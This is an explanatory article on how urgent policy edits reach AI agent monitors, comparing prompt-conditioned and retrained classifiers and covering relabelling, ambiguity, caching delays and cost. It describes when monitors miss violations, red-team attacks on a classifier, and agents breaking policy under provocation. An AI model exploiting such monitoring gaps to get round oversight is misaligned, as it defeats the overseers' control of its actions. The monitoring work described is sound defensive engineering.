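# How urgent policy changes reach AI monitors: editing the prompt versus retraining

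## What has to change when a rule changes

An AI agent is a language model that runs commands, edits files, queries databases and sends requests to other systems until it has finished a task. Organisations that deploy agents write policies, which are rules about which tools an agent may use, on what data and under what conditions. An agent sometimes breaks a policy even when the policy is in its instructions. Shang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *AgentPolicyForge*, sent an agent built on Claude Sonnet 5 requests designed to provoke violations. Tool calls that broke the policy went through in over 98% of these episodes when the agent's instructions left out the policy, and in 13 to 15% when they included it.

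For that reason, many organisations run a second model alongside the agent. This monitor judges an action, a message or other content against the policy and returns a verdict, often before the action runs. Anthropic made one such monitor the default for new sessions of its coding agent on the Pro, Max and Team plans (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). Policies sometimes have to change immediately, for example when a software package turns out to carry malware or a regulator issues an order. What has to change in the monitor depends on how it was given the rules.

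### What a monitor receives, and what its verdict does

Shang and colleagues write the monitor's input as z = (q, c, Π, s, Σ). Here q is the user's request, c the tool call that the agent proposes, Π the policy, s the visible state of the environment before the call, and Σ the schema, a description of what the tool accepts. The policy consists of permitted tools, permitted resources, and conditions on the call's arguments and on the state. A call breaks the policy if it uses a tool or resource that isn't permitted, or fails a condition that applies to it. For example, a company may let its agent transfer money but cap each transfer at $500, so a larger transfer would break the policy even though the tool is permitted. Most rule edits add, remove or reword an entry in one of these parts of Π.

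Real monitors differ in how much of the context they get. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the classifier that judges Claude Code's actions receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's own prose so that the agent cannot persuade the classifier, and removes tool outputs because they may contain hostile instructions. The reviewer for OpenAI's coding agent Codex gets more context. OpenAI's *Auto-review* lists tool outputs among the reviewer's inputs, and the reviewer can also run read-only checks.

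A monitor can apply a rule only if it receives the facts the rule depends on, so a new rule sometimes needs a new input as well as new wording. Anthropic's configuration reference for Claude Code gives the example of a rule that depends on whether a code repository is public. The command that would check this prints its answer as tool output, which the classifier does not receive, so the user may have to state the fact in a message.

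Verdicts can also have more than two levels. Shang and colleagues use five, from Pass through Monitor, Verify and Modify to Block, and in their main evaluation only Block stops the call. *AgentTrust* (2026) has four, including "review", which sends the case to a human or a secondary policy. Claude Code returns a denial to the agent with a reason, and the agent looks for a safer way. After three denials in a row or twenty in a session, the software stops the agent and turns to the human.

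Many agent actions never reach a monitor. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 Codex actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 ran without review because they stayed within the sandbox, the restricted area where the agent may work freely. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and denied 7. A new rule in the reviewer's policy would not have affected the 9,280. If the sandbox or a list of pre-approved commands already allows the newly forbidden action, somebody has to change the sandbox or the list too.

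### Two kinds of monitor

Claude Code's classifier is a prompt-conditioned monitor, meaning that it receives the written policy as input with each case it judges. Its prompt is a fixed template with three slots, for what counts as trusted infrastructure, what to block, and what to exempt. The entries are ordinary prose, so someone can change a rule by editing a sentence. Anthropic advises customers to write the entries the way they would describe their infrastructure to a new engineer.

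A retrained monitor has no such sentence to edit. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), people train the classifiers behind OpenAI's Moderation API by curating thousands of examples of safe and unsafe content under a policy fixed in advance. The classifier never receives the policy itself and infers the boundary from what the examples on each side have in common. A new rule therefore requires new examples and new weights, the numbers inside the model that training adjusts. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) makes much the same distinction for chatbot conversations, between "fixed-taxonomy" guardrails and guardrails that take the policy "in context".

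Trained classifiers are still used, even though editing a written policy is much easier than retraining, partly because they run fast and need little computing, and partly because they can be more accurate. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labelled samples could still beat gpt-oss-safeguard, its open model that reasons from a supplied policy. Many deployments use both. For biology and self-harm, OpenAI uses small trained classifiers to pick out relevant content, which a larger model, Safety Reasoner, then judges against a detailed written taxonomy. This saves computing, but it means that editing the policy may not be enough without retraining. If a new rule covers material that the small classifiers haven't learned to pick out, that material won't reach Safety Reasoner, so changing the policy text there won't help.

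The two kinds also overlap. Shang and colleagues' monitor receives the policy with every case, but they also fine-tuned it over ten rounds on examples of compliant and violating calls. Patterns learned in such training may persist after the policy changes. *SingGuard* (2026), from the SingGuard Team at Ant Group, warns that moderation models often learn to match surface patterns to fixed labels, so new policy text in the prompt does not guarantee a new judgment. OpenAI says it can update Safety Reasoner's policies in production faster than it could retrain a classifier, though it gives no figure. Even a fast update may leave some verdicts unchanged.

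### The kinds of rule edit

A hypothetical company lets its coding agents install software packages from public registries, the open repositories from which most programmers download code. After an incident with a malicious package, the company decides that agents may install only from an internal mirror, its own vetted copy of the packages. The only exception is for approved security patches, which may still come from outside.

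Real deployments have rules much like this one. An organisation can name its internal package registry in Claude Code's configuration, and the classifier then blocks installs that bypass it for a public one. Some of the enforcement needs no model. OpenAI runs its own coding agents behind a network policy that allows expected destinations, blocks unwanted ones and requires approval for unfamiliar domains. A plain block on the public registries' addresses would enforce the invented company's ban very reliably, but it would also stop the security patches. The monitor therefore has to tell approved patches from ordinary installs.

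The ban is only one sort of edit. The table sets out five, with examples that the same company might come up with.

| Edit | Example | Verdicts that should change |
|---|---|---|
| Adding a prohibition | No installs from public registries | Permitted to forbidden |
| Tightening a threshold | A package must be 30 days old, where 7 used to do | Permitted to forbidden |
| Adding an exception | An existing ban gains an exemption for approved patches | Forbidden to permitted |
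| Splitting a category | "Package install" becomes "product dependency" and "developer tool", with separate rules | Either way, or only the category named |
| Deleting a rule | The ban on installs outside working hours goes | Forbidden to permitted |

Researchers make these types of edits to test monitors. *Jev-Guard* (2026), which deals with agent actions, includes edits that cut a data retention limit from 90 days to 30 and edits that split categories. The SingGuard Team adds two subtler edits: changing how much evidence or intent a rule requires, and changing which rule takes precedence when two conflict.

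A new rule can raise problems of priority even when the company never meant to change which rules take precedence. Claude Code has hard denials, which neither an exception nor the user can lift, and soft denials, which either can. Suppose the company writes its ban as a soft denial. One of the default exceptions Anthropic describes covers packages already declared in a repository's manifest, its list of dependencies. That exception could lift the new ban for many everyday installs, and a user could also lift it by explicitly asking for a public package. A hard denial would hold, but it would also override a separate exception for security patches, so the company would have to write that exemption into the ban itself. Zhang and colleagues included exceptions in their benchmark for a related reason, since an exception can waive a rule that a conversation would otherwise violate. They also included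 conditional rules, which can turn otherwise compliant conduct into a violation.

Administrators can delete rules by accident. In Claude Code's settings, a list of custom rules replaces the built-in list unless it contains a marker that keeps the defaults. An administrator who adds one soft denial and forgets the marker deletes every built-in soft denial, including the one against production deployments.

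### Opposite errors

A monitor that keeps following the old rule will miss violations after the organisation tightens its policy, and will block permitted actions (over-blocking) after the organisation loosens it. An update can also overshoot, so that a monitor that has learned that public registries are bad blocks the approved patches too. *PolicyShiftGuard* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that some image monitors block whenever a risky cue is visible, while others pass whatever looks harmless under a coarse general rule. Neither habit works once the policy can vary, because the right verdict then depends on both the image and the policy in force. The same holds for a package install, where the registry's address is the cue.

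When a monitor wrongly blocks a coding agent's action, Anthropic reckons that the agent loses a single retry and then usually finds another way. A missed violation has already run, and in Shang and colleagues' scoring, a later block does not undo it. Making the whole monitor stricter in an emergency reduces misses, but it adds false blocks under every rule, including those that nobody wanted to change. Anthropic's classifier illustrates the tradeoff. It has a fast stage instructed to err on the side of blocking, and a slower stage that reasons about whatever the fast one flagged. The fast stage alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions in real internal traffic and missed 6.6% of dangerous ones. With the slower stage added, false blocks fell to 0.4% and misses rose to 17%. The miss rates are rough because they rest on only 52 real actions.

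Over-blocking can also lead to missed violations when users find ways to avoid the checks. Trębacz and colleagues found that people who had to approve too many requests by hand switched to an unrestricted mode or wrote blanket permissions, such as one for every command that begins with "python". That finding concerns human approval prompts, but a monitor that keeps stopping legitimate work gives people the same reason to bypass it.

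### Measuring an update

The company's rules before and after the decision are two policy versions, each an identifiable text with a date. A case is changed if its correct verdict differs between the two versions, and unchanged otherwise. An ordinary install from a public registry is a changed case. An approved security patch from the same registry is unchanged, because the company permitted it before and still does.

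In the invented example, the monitor receives 10,000 actions an hour, 50 of which are changed cases. The company also has a test set of 200 cases, labelled afresh under the new version, with 40 changed and 160 unchanged. It had to pick the changed cases deliberately because a random sample of 200 live actions would contain about one.

Propagation time is the time from the decision to change a rule until the monitor judges live actions under the new rule. It includes drafting and testing the new wording and, for retraining, collecting examples. It also includes any delay between saving the updated file and the live monitor using it.

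Fidelity is the share of changed cases on which the updated monitor gives the verdict the new rule requires. High fidelity is easy to achieve on its own. In the example, all the changed cases go from permitted to forbidden, so a monitor could reach perfect fidelity by blocking every install, which would leave the agents unable to install anything.

Counting regressions exposes such a monitor. A regression is an unchanged case that the monitor judged correctly before the update and judges wrongly after it. Blocking a security patch or an install from the internal mirror would be a regression. Regressions also occur in updates that succeed overall. When Anthropic strengthened Claude Code's classifier after two weeks of simulated attacks by Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, the new version caught about half of the attacks in a held-out set that the old one had missed, but it missed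 about 2% of those that the old one had caught. Across all the attacks, the old miss rate was 12%, so the old version had caught roughly seven times as many attacks as it missed, and losing 2% of the caught attacks is a larger loss than it sounds next to gaining half of the missed ones.

Residual old behaviour means verdicts that still follow the old rule after the company declares the update complete. Unlike low fidelity, which shows up on the test set, it shows up in live use. The monitor might get all 40 changed cases right on the test set and still, three weeks later, let an agent install a package from a public registry. One copy of the monitor may never have received the new version, or the agent may have phrased the command in a way that no test case covered.

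## Working out which verdicts the new rule should change

Measuring fidelity and regressions requires knowing the right verdict for each test case under the new rule. A company that edits a prompt needs these verdicts to check whether the edit worked, while one that retrains needs them earlier, and in much larger numbers, as training examples.

### Relabelling a fixed test set

People take test cases that already have verdicts under the old policy version and label them again under the new one. The cases whose two verdicts differ are the ones the rule change affects. Both rounds have to use the same cases, because otherwise a shift in the labels could come from different material and not from the rule.

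In the package example, 40 of the 200 test cases go from permitted to forbidden. None should go the other way, because the company only added a prohibition. If one does, either a labeller made a mistake or the new wording accidentally permits something the old wording forbade. The share of changed cases depends on the rule and on how people chose the cases. In the social media benchmark built for *CaseLaw* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a revision changed 20% of the labels.

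An organisation that skips this step may block its own update. *Persona Guardrail* (2026), a framework for guarding AI agents, runs every candidate policy on test sets that include a "golden" set of clear-cut behaviours, and keeps the old policy active if the candidate fails. Suppose the company's golden set contains an ordinary install from a public registry, labelled as permitted. Until somebody changes that label, the test will count it as an error when a monitor correctly applies the ban.

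The comparison also assumes that only the rule changed between the two rounds of labelling. *Dual-Axis Policy Entailment* (2026), a benchmark of paired policies, shows how wrong that assumption can be. The original annotators were told to mark two policies as unrelated only if their subjects were clearly different. Two later coders used a stricter codebook and matched the original labels on only 43 to 45% of pairs, though they largely agreed with each other. A simple comparison would have counted more than half the pairs as changed, although the policies stayed the same.

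Ordinary mistakes have a smaller effect of the same kind. If the relabellers get 5% of the 160 unchanged cases wrong, they will wrongly list eight cases as changed. To estimate this noise, the company could ask the same people to label a sample under the old version too, without showing them the earlier labels. Any verdict in that sample that differs from the earlier label changed for some reason other than the new rule.

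Song and colleagues avoid much of the relabelling by recording facts and verdicts separately. For their image benchmark, three models recorded attributes such as whether a picture shows a real weapon or a medical setting. Explicit rules then computed the verdict under each policy. The company could likewise store the registry, the release and the approval record for every install in its test set, and get new labels by applying the amended rule to them. This works only if the rule can be written as a test on recorded facts.

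### Pinterest's framework

Pinterest has published the fullest account of this procedure in use, though for content moderation rather than agents. *Decision Quality Evaluation Framework at Pinterest* (Tian, Paine and colleagues, 2026) describes a trusted "golden set" of content that subject-matter experts label and adjudicate. The experts are expensive, so the set is small, and Pinterest uses it to grade cheaper labellers, both human and machine. Every label is tied to a fixed version of the policy.

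To choose new items for its golden set, Pinterest trains a model to estimate how likely an item is to be in the set already, and favours those with low scores. It also sorts content into 256 broad visual clusters and tracks how many of them the set covers. This makes the set varied, but it doesn't guarantee many items whose verdicts the new policy changes, because an item can be unlike everything else in the set and still have the same verdict under both policy versions.

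When a policy changes, the experts relabel the existing set under the new guidelines. A Sankey diagram then connects the old labels to the new ones with bands whose widths show how many items moved. Policy staff can check the diagram before anyone changes a reviewer's instructions or a model's prompt. If a wide band ran from "permitted" to "forbidden" after a supposedly minor clarification, they would know to reconsider the wording.

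Pinterest then scores human reviewers and new prompts against the new labels alone. It measures correctness with the usual error rates and measures consistency between labellers with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed rate of agreement and pₑ is the rate expected by chance. If two reviewers each permit 80% of cases, they would be expected to agree on 68% by chance, so agreement on 90% gives a kappa of only about 0.69. Tian and colleagues treat a low kappa as a sign of an ambiguous policy or poor training. If reviewers agree with each other but not with the experts, they have probably misunderstood the policy in the same way.

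The published scores are for adult content, in percentage points relative to a single non-expert reviewer. A majority vote of three reviewers was 3.6 points more accurate. Gemini 2.5 Pro, with a prompt meant to balance the two kinds of error, caught 22.5 points more of the violating content but wrongly flagged 47.7 points more of the harmless content. The prompt made a large difference for GPT-5, which caught 13.5 points more violations than the reviewer with the balanced prompt but 10.3 points fewer with a prompt meant to minimise false alarms.

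These figures leave out most of the information needed for an urgent update. Tian and colleagues don't report how long the experts took to relabel the set, a before-and-after comparison, or a separate score for changed cases. They argue that an overall score against the new labels is enough to detect regressions, since a labeller that gets worse at applying rules still in force will score lower.

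A monitor's overall score can rise even if it gets worse on the unchanged cases, as long as it improves enough on the changed ones. Suppose the company's old monitor was perfect under the old rule, and the new rule changes 40 of 200 verdicts. Against the new labels, the old monitor gets 160 cases right, or 80%. An updated monitor that gets all 40 changed cases right but breaks 12 unchanged ones scores 94%, which is 14 points higher despite the 12 regressions. Anyone with both sets of labels can find these regressions without extra labelling by scoring changed and unchanged cases separately.

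### Clauses that leave the verdict open

Relabelling sometimes stalls because the new text doesn't settle the case. Suppose that an hour after the incident, the company's security team writes, "Agents may install packages only from the internal mirror, except for approved security patches." An agent then asks to install a patch that the team approved that morning. The installer would fetch the patch from the public registry, along with a small helper library that the previous version didn't need.

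| Install from a public registry | Old version | New version, exception covers the patch alone | New version, exception covers whatever the patch needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary library | Permitted | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Approved patch, no new dependencies | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted |
| Approved patch that needs a new helper library | Permitted | Forbidden | Permitted |

Both readings are defensible, though the narrow one leaves a known vulnerability unpatched and the wide one allows unvetted code of the sort that caused the incident. Blocking the install counts towards the monitor's fidelity under the narrow reading and as a regression under the wide one. Improving the monitor can't settle which it is, because the company hasn't decided which reading it intends.

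The sentence has other faults typical of hurried drafting. "Approved" is undefined, so a labeller can't tell whether a maintainer's announcement is enough or the company's security team has to sign off. The exception has no time limit, so an approval given today might still allow the same package from outside next year, long after the mirror has its own copy. The ban may also conflict with an older rule, such as one requiring agents to apply critical updates within 24 hours, if the approval takes two days.

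A better draft would limit the exception to releases the security team has named and the exact dependency versions listed in the approval. The exception would end once the mirror carries them, and the ban would take priority over the 24-hour rule.

Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026), in *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, propose a way to find such gaps before release. They give a varied group of raters a set of concrete cases, ask whether the policy permits each one and, separately, whether it prohibits it, and combine the two answers into one judgment. If x is the average judgment that a case is permitted, its disagreement score is 4x(1 − x), which runs from 0 when everyone firmly agrees to 1 at an even split. The policy's score is the average over all cases. If six of ten raters would permit the patch with the helper library and four would forbid it, that case scores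 0.96. With the two clear cases at 0, the average is only 0.32, so a drafter should also look at the individual scores.

Models can stand in for the raters, with some loss of accuracy. Across 20 university speech policies, scores from simulated raters had a rank correlation of 0.48 with scores from people. Asking a model directly how ambiguous a policy was worked much worse. When policies were written to sound clearer or vaguer than they were, this method ranked them in nearly the reverse order. A drafter in a hurry should therefore ask models to judge cases rather than ask them whether the rule is clear.

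Some written rules can be read in many ways. He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025), in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, had five open models judge chatbot responses against 56 rules adapted from Anthropic's published principles for Claude. For 20 of the rules, at least one model dissented in more than half the scenarios. Many of these rules are very general, such as one requiring a response to "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", so a rule about package registries should produce less disagreement. Telling the models how to read a rule, for instance narrowly or broadly, generally reduced the disagreement. The company could likewise add a line saying that exceptions to the ban are to be read narrowly.

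Without such guidance, the monitor still returns a verdict, so the gap is hard to see. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) describes this risk in legal interpretation, where a model may settle on one reading of a contested term and present it as fact. A prompt-conditioned monitor may interpret the exception differently from case to case, while a retrained monitor learns whichever reading its labellers preferred.

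### Who supplies the labels

The person who wrote the rule may not notice that the text leaves out something they meant, and the monitor receives only the text. This is a drawback to having them label the cases, though they are the obvious choice in an emergency. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) describes a method that largely separates writing standards from applying them. Experts who mostly had no part in writing the standards apply them, a senior expert settles each disputed item, and repeated disputes over one standard lead to a revision of its wording. The company could do this on a small scale within hours, with two colleagues labelling and the rule's author deciding the cases where they disagree.

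Models label items faster than human annotators and often more consistently. In *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation*, Berlin and Swanda (2026) had three human annotators and three frontier models label 392 test items using the same long category definitions. For non-violent crime, the humans were not unanimous on 30.1% of items, compared with 8.4% for the models. The gap was much smaller for harassment, at 4.3% against 3.8%. Berlin and Swanda, who work at Cisco, a vendor of AI security products, found that annotators often relied on intuition where the document gave a rule. They consider it too expensive to retrain annotators after every revision.

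Berlin and Swanda's definitions were far more detailed than an emergency rule is likely to be. The one for harassment runs to over 300 lines. When the models had only a paragraph, which is much closer to a hastily written rule, pairs of them disagreed on between 2 and 66 of every 1,000 real ChatGPT conversations, depending on the model and category. With the full document, the stronger models' rate fell below 3. Even then, most of the remaining disputes that the researchers checked by hand were ambiguous, with each model citing a different provision of the document.

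Another option is for a model to propose labels and a person to check them. Shang and colleagues did this for agent actions. Claude Sonnet 5 proposed the test labels, and one reviewer checked each. They later had a reviewer judge 100 episodes without seeing the labels, but this measured agreement with the labels, not whether the labels were right. A reviewer who sees a proposed answer first may also accept it too readily. In the audit by Song and colleagues, people who judged images without seeing the answers were right 88% and 90% of the time on the two halves of the benchmark, while people who saw the answers accepted 95% of them as reasonable. Song and colleagues take the gap as a sign that well-labelled cases are still easy to misjudge, but it could also mean that reviewers approved answers they wouldn't have reached themselves.

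Labels are least reliable near the boundary of a rule, where many changed cases lie. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), an expert relabelled 120 TikTok comments without seeing the crowd's verdicts. The expert agreed with the crowd on 96.3% of the comments where the crowd had been unanimous, but on only 71.8% of those where it had been split. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) reports that models also disagree with people and with each other mostly on texts that people disagree about.

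That pattern suggests how to use an expert who has only an hour. Several models from different vendors label every case, and the expert reviews the ones they disagree on, plus a small sample of the unanimous ones in case the models share a mistake. Pinterest also uses expert-labelled sets to decide whether a model may label at all. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) reports that the model labeller came within about 3.2% of human reviewers' accuracy on such sets. For a new rule, experts have to label such a set first.

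### How many changed cases are enough

If the updated monitor gets 36 of the company's 40 changed cases right, its measured fidelity is 90%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 77% to 96%. Even if a monitor makes no errors on n independent cases, its true error rate could be as high as about 3/n at the same confidence level. For 40 cases that is roughly 7%, or three to four missed violations an hour at the company's rate of 50 changed cases an hour. Ruling out an error rate above 5% takes 59 changed cases without a mistake, and ruling out one above 1% takes 299.

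Evaluations often have few positive cases, even outside emergencies. Berlin and Swanda warn that one of their categories had as few as 16. A perfect score on 16 cases would still be consistent with a true error rate of about 17%.

These sums assume that the test cases resemble live ones and differ from one another. The company learns little more from thirty copies of the same install command with different package names than from one. The set should also include installs made indirectly through a script or a configuration file. Changed cases are rare in live traffic, so somebody has to search the logs for them or write them. Dong and colleagues generate difficult cases by giving a model two policies and asking for situations that comply with one and violate the other. The same request should produce candidates for changed cases if the two policies are the old and new versions, but people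 would still have to label them.

Adding more cases doesn't help much once most of the measurement error comes from wrong labels. If 5% of the labels on changed cases are wrong, a monitor that applies the rule perfectly will score about 95%, however large the set. Once the company has a few dozen changed cases, it would probably learn more from having a second person check the labels than from adding another hundred cases labelled by only one person.

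## Delivering new policy text to a monitor that reads it

Once the company has agreed on the wording of its ban and labelled its test cases, it has to get the new text into the prompt of every running copy of the monitor. This requires no training, but it takes several steps, and the old text can remain in use after most of them. The times in the table are rough estimates for the hypothetical company.

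| Step | Likely time | How the old text can survive |
|---|---|---|
| Approve the text and save it as a new version | Hours, mostly people's time | Somebody saves the edit but never releases it |
| Assemble the prompt | Under a second | A running program keeps the policy it loaded at startup |
| Test on the 200 labelled cases | Under a minute to most of an hour | The test loads the new file while live monitors load another |
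| Distribute to servers or developers' machines | A minute to an hour | Local caches and fallback copies |
| Reach agent sessions already under way | Minutes to weeks | Some settings apply only from the next session |

### From approval to live use

Uber separates editing a policy from releasing it. In *Persona Guardrail*, its system for checking users' requests to its agents and the agents' responses, policy writers work on an editable copy. Releasing the policy copies its lists of allowed and blocked requests and responses into a snapshot that later edits don't affect. This keeps half-finished wording out of production, but a saved edit changes no verdicts until somebody releases a new snapshot.

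After testing and human review, Uber sends the snapshot out as configuration, so engineers don't have to redeploy the software that runs the model. The system logs the policy version with every decision. With a similar log, the company could find the first live verdict under its ban and calculate the propagation time.

Assembling the prompt takes almost no time, but how soon a policy change takes effect also depends on when the program reads the policy. Mozilla.ai's any-guardrail library takes the policy when a program creates the monitor, according to its *gpt-oss-safeguard* documentation. A server that created its monitor on Monday would therefore keep using Monday's policy, even if the policy file had changed since, until somebody restarted the server or recreated the monitor.

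A quick test should check the replies' format as well as their verdicts. The same library treats a reply without a readable verdict as a violation, so an edit that garbled the output instructions could block every install. The test's duration depends on the model. At 13 seconds a case, 200 cases take 44 minutes one at a time, or a little over two minutes with twenty running at once. Uber adds a trial on live traffic and a limited release, which make the update safer but slower.

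### Old copies

Many applications fetch their prompts from a central store and keep a local copy, called a cache, to save time. Langfuse's *I'm not seeing the latest version of my prompt. Why?* explains how this delays edits to Langfuse prompts. The local copy counts as fresh for 60 seconds by default. The first request after that still gets the old text while the software fetches the new version in the background. A monitor that had no cases overnight could therefore judge its first case of the morning under yesterday's policy. LangChain's *PromptCache* also returns old text during a refresh, though a background process refreshes outdated entries.

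Developers can also give Langfuse a fallback prompt, which the application uses if it has no local copy and can't reach the store. If nobody updates the fallback, a server that restarts during an outage will apply the old rule.

Distribution takes longer when the rules have to reach every developer's machine. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code receives an organisation's new settings, including those for its classifier, at the next startup or at an hourly check. If the machines' checks are spread evenly over the hour, the average wait is 30 minutes. If the new rule changes the verdict in 50 cases an hour, about 25 would be judged under the old rule before every machine had the new one. Checking every five minutes would cut that to about two. Comet's *Roll out cost policies* describes roughly that interval for rules on what coding agents may spend, although some of its settings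 take effect only at the next session.

Restarting Claude Code should usually shorten the wait, but at startup it can apply a locally saved policy, which it replaces only after a successful fetch. A machine that can't reach the server may therefore start with the old rules. Anthropic also warns that a session left open for weeks can lag behind a rollout. Administrators can require a minimum software version, but this only stops outdated software from starting and doesn't end sessions already running.

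Even after the company updates the monitor's prompt, a script that the monitor approved before the ban may still be installing packages. The agent may also have the old rule in its own instructions and keep proposing installs that the monitor now denies. For the first hour, the company could use the cruder network block on public registries, and lift it once the monitors have the new text.

Model providers' prompt caching is much less of a worry. OpenAI's version stores the intermediate results of processing a prompt and reuses them only if the beginning of a later prompt matches exactly. The model has to process everything from the first edited word onwards. An old entry may stay in storage for hours, but it can't produce a verdict under the old rule unless an application sends the old policy again. The edit just makes the first request slower and more expensive, and on newer models developers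 can prepare the cache in advance.

Some monitors keep the processed policy for the length of an answer. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) describes a monitor for chatbot answers that reads the policy once and then scores each new token (a word or piece of a word) as the chatbot produces it. A policy edit that arrives halfway through an answer would presumably take effect only from the next answer.

### gpt-oss-safeguard and Safety Reasoner

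OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard in October 2025 as an open version of the approach behind Safety Reasoner, its internal monitor. It comes as two models, which anyone can download and run on their own servers. According to OpenAI, the larger one has 117 billion parameters, about 5 billion of them active at a time, and fits on a single H100, a data-centre chip. The smaller one has 21 billion parameters and responds faster.

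OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* puts the written policy in the system message, the part of the prompt meant for standing instructions, and the text to judge in the user message. The model writes out its reasoning, then gives a verdict in the format the policy specifies, which can be a single digit or a label with the rule's number and a short justification. Developers can set the reasoning effort to low, medium or high.

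OpenAI began Safety Reasoner's training with reinforcement fine-tuning, which adjusts a model's weights to make rewarded answers more likely. The model labelled content under a policy and was rewarded when its labels matched those of human experts. This was meant to teach it how to get from a policy to a verdict, so that it could apply policies it hadn't seen in training. OpenAI gives less detail about gpt-oss-safeguard, but says it fine-tuned its general gpt-oss models to reason from a supplied policy. Both were built mainly to classify content, so their results may not carry over to judging an agent's commands.

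OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports an internal test in which each model received several policies at once. An answer counted as correct only if it matched the expected labels under every policy. Safety Reasoner scored 52.2%, the larger open model 46.3% and the smaller one 43.6%. OpenAI says in its announcement that both open models beat gpt-5-thinking, a much larger general model, but the smaller one's lead was only 0.4 percentage points.

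The scores look low partly because a model has to get every policy right to pass. With five policies, a model that was right 86% of the time on each, independently, would get all five right about 47% of the time. OpenAI doesn't say how many policies it used. It tells developers that adding policies to one prompt causes "small but meaningful" losses in accuracy, so a company that keeps adding emergency rules to the same prompt could make its monitor less accurate. The test didn't compare verdicts before and after an edit.

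Besides the accuracy gap with well-trained classifiers, the main limit OpenAI states is that the models need a lot of time and computing. The user guide goes further than the announcement on accuracy, saying that classifiers trained on thousands of examples will *likely* do better. A company that replaces a well-trained classifier with a prompted model to make the next rule change easier may therefore lose some accuracy on its existing rules.

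### How fast is an update?

OpenAI says it can update Safety Reasoner's policies faster than it could retrain a classifier, but outsiders can't test the tool to check this. Neither the announcement nor the technical report gives a duration for either method. The user guide says developers can update or test a policy "instantly", but that leaves out the time people spend on the wording, the labels and the release.

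The claim is still plausible, since retraining needs many more labelled examples than editing the prompt. It is less clear how much time editing the prompt saves, because both routes also need an approved rule and a release.

OpenAI claimed in *Using GPT‑4 for content moderation* (2023) that its method for writing and refining policy cut the cycle of policy changes "from months to hours", but gave no measurements to support this. Experts labelled a small set of examples, GPT-4 labelled the same set from the written policy, and the experts used the disagreements to find unclear wording, repeating the process until they were satisfied. OpenAI also suggested using GPT-4's labels to fine-tune a much smaller model for large volumes of content, but later policy changes would then have to wait for retraining again.

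Since then, OpenAI has trained models specifically to follow supplied policies and has published ready-made teen-safety policies written as prompts. Uber's engineers also tried a fine-tuned classifier for their agents, but it got worse when the boundary of what an agent should do changed. They would have had to retrain it periodically, so they chose a prompted model instead. Uber's account doesn't give the time from deciding on a policy change to enforcing it either.

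*A Self-Improving Architecture for Dynamic Safety in Large Language Models* (2025) reports timings for a research prototype, though for a much simpler process. After an attack got past the first filter, a model wrote a new rule in about two seconds. The filter then added 11 to 15 milliseconds to each request. The rules were text patterns or comparisons with known attacks. The two seconds covered only the model's writing, not the drafting, labelling and approval that an organisation's rule needs.

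For the hypothetical company, human work would probably cause most of the delay. Suppose it spends three hours on drafting, labelling and approval, a few minutes on testing, and up to an hour on distribution. Faster distribution could then save an hour at most. That hour still matters because the company's agents are still installing packages that the approved rule forbids.

### The cost of reading the policy every time

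A prompt-conditioned monitor is easy to edit, but the policy in its prompt adds computation to every verdict. The model first processes the whole prompt, and most language models compare each token with all those before it, so a longer policy takes longer to process. The model then writes its answer one token at a time. If it reasons before answering, it also tends to write more when there are more rules.

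Trained classifiers avoid this extra computation and can be much faster. *BabelSafe* (2026) measured an average of 13.3 seconds per item for the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard model, compared with 0.11 seconds for Llama Guard 3 8B, a Meta safety classifier with built-in categories. *BabelSafe* presents a competing monitor, and lower reasoning effort or a different server setup could change the result. But OpenAI's own figures also suggest that the computation is substantial, with safety reasoning taking up to 16% of total computing in some of its launches.

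OpenAI sometimes runs Safety Reasoner in the background so that users don't have to wait, and it can still intervene if it finds unsafe content. This is riskier for agents, because if the verdict on a package install arrives 13 seconds late, any malware in the package may already have run.

Shorter policies are cheaper to run and may work better. OpenAI says that gpt-oss-safeguard can handle policies of about 10,000 tokens, but that early tests suggested 400 to 600 was best. At the company's 10,000 actions an hour, a 500-token policy adds 5 million tokens an hour, and a 10,000-token policy adds 100 million. Caching narrows the difference in cost. Most of OpenAI's newer hosted models charge a tenth of the usual price for cached text, so the long policy would cost about as much as 10 million ordinary tokens. The short policy would still be cheaper, even though it is below the 1,024-token minimum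 for caching.

Uber relies heavily on caching. Instructions and policy make up about 93% of the tokens its monitor receives, and they are the same across requests, so the server can reuse most of its work. The monitor also saves time by answering with a single token, though this gives no explanation for the verdict. The median time on one chip was 19 to 25 milliseconds, excluding network delays. Uber rejects prompts above a maximum length, which make up about 2.1% of its production traffic, so a longer policy could cause it to reject more legitimate requests.

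Another remedy is to retrieve only the rules relevant to each case. *Jev-Guard* does this with a tree of policies, and a full review takes about 240 milliseconds. With retrieval, the company would also have to add the new ban to whatever index or tree the monitor uses to find rules. Otherwise, the monitor will never receive the ban, even if the policy document is up to date.

Developers can also shorten the reasoning. Song and colleagues trained an image monitor to answer in about five tokens, which cut its response time from 273 to 164 milliseconds. In *LPG*, Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026) replaced written reasoning with ten internal steps, which made verdicts about 11 times faster than those of a comparable reasoning model.

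Using a smaller model is simpler, but it can greatly reduce accuracy. The smallest model Uber tried had a median time of 81 milliseconds, against 95 for the one it chose, but it approved only 49 to 67% of legitimate requests. The chosen model approved 99 to 100%.

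## Whether verdicts follow the edited text

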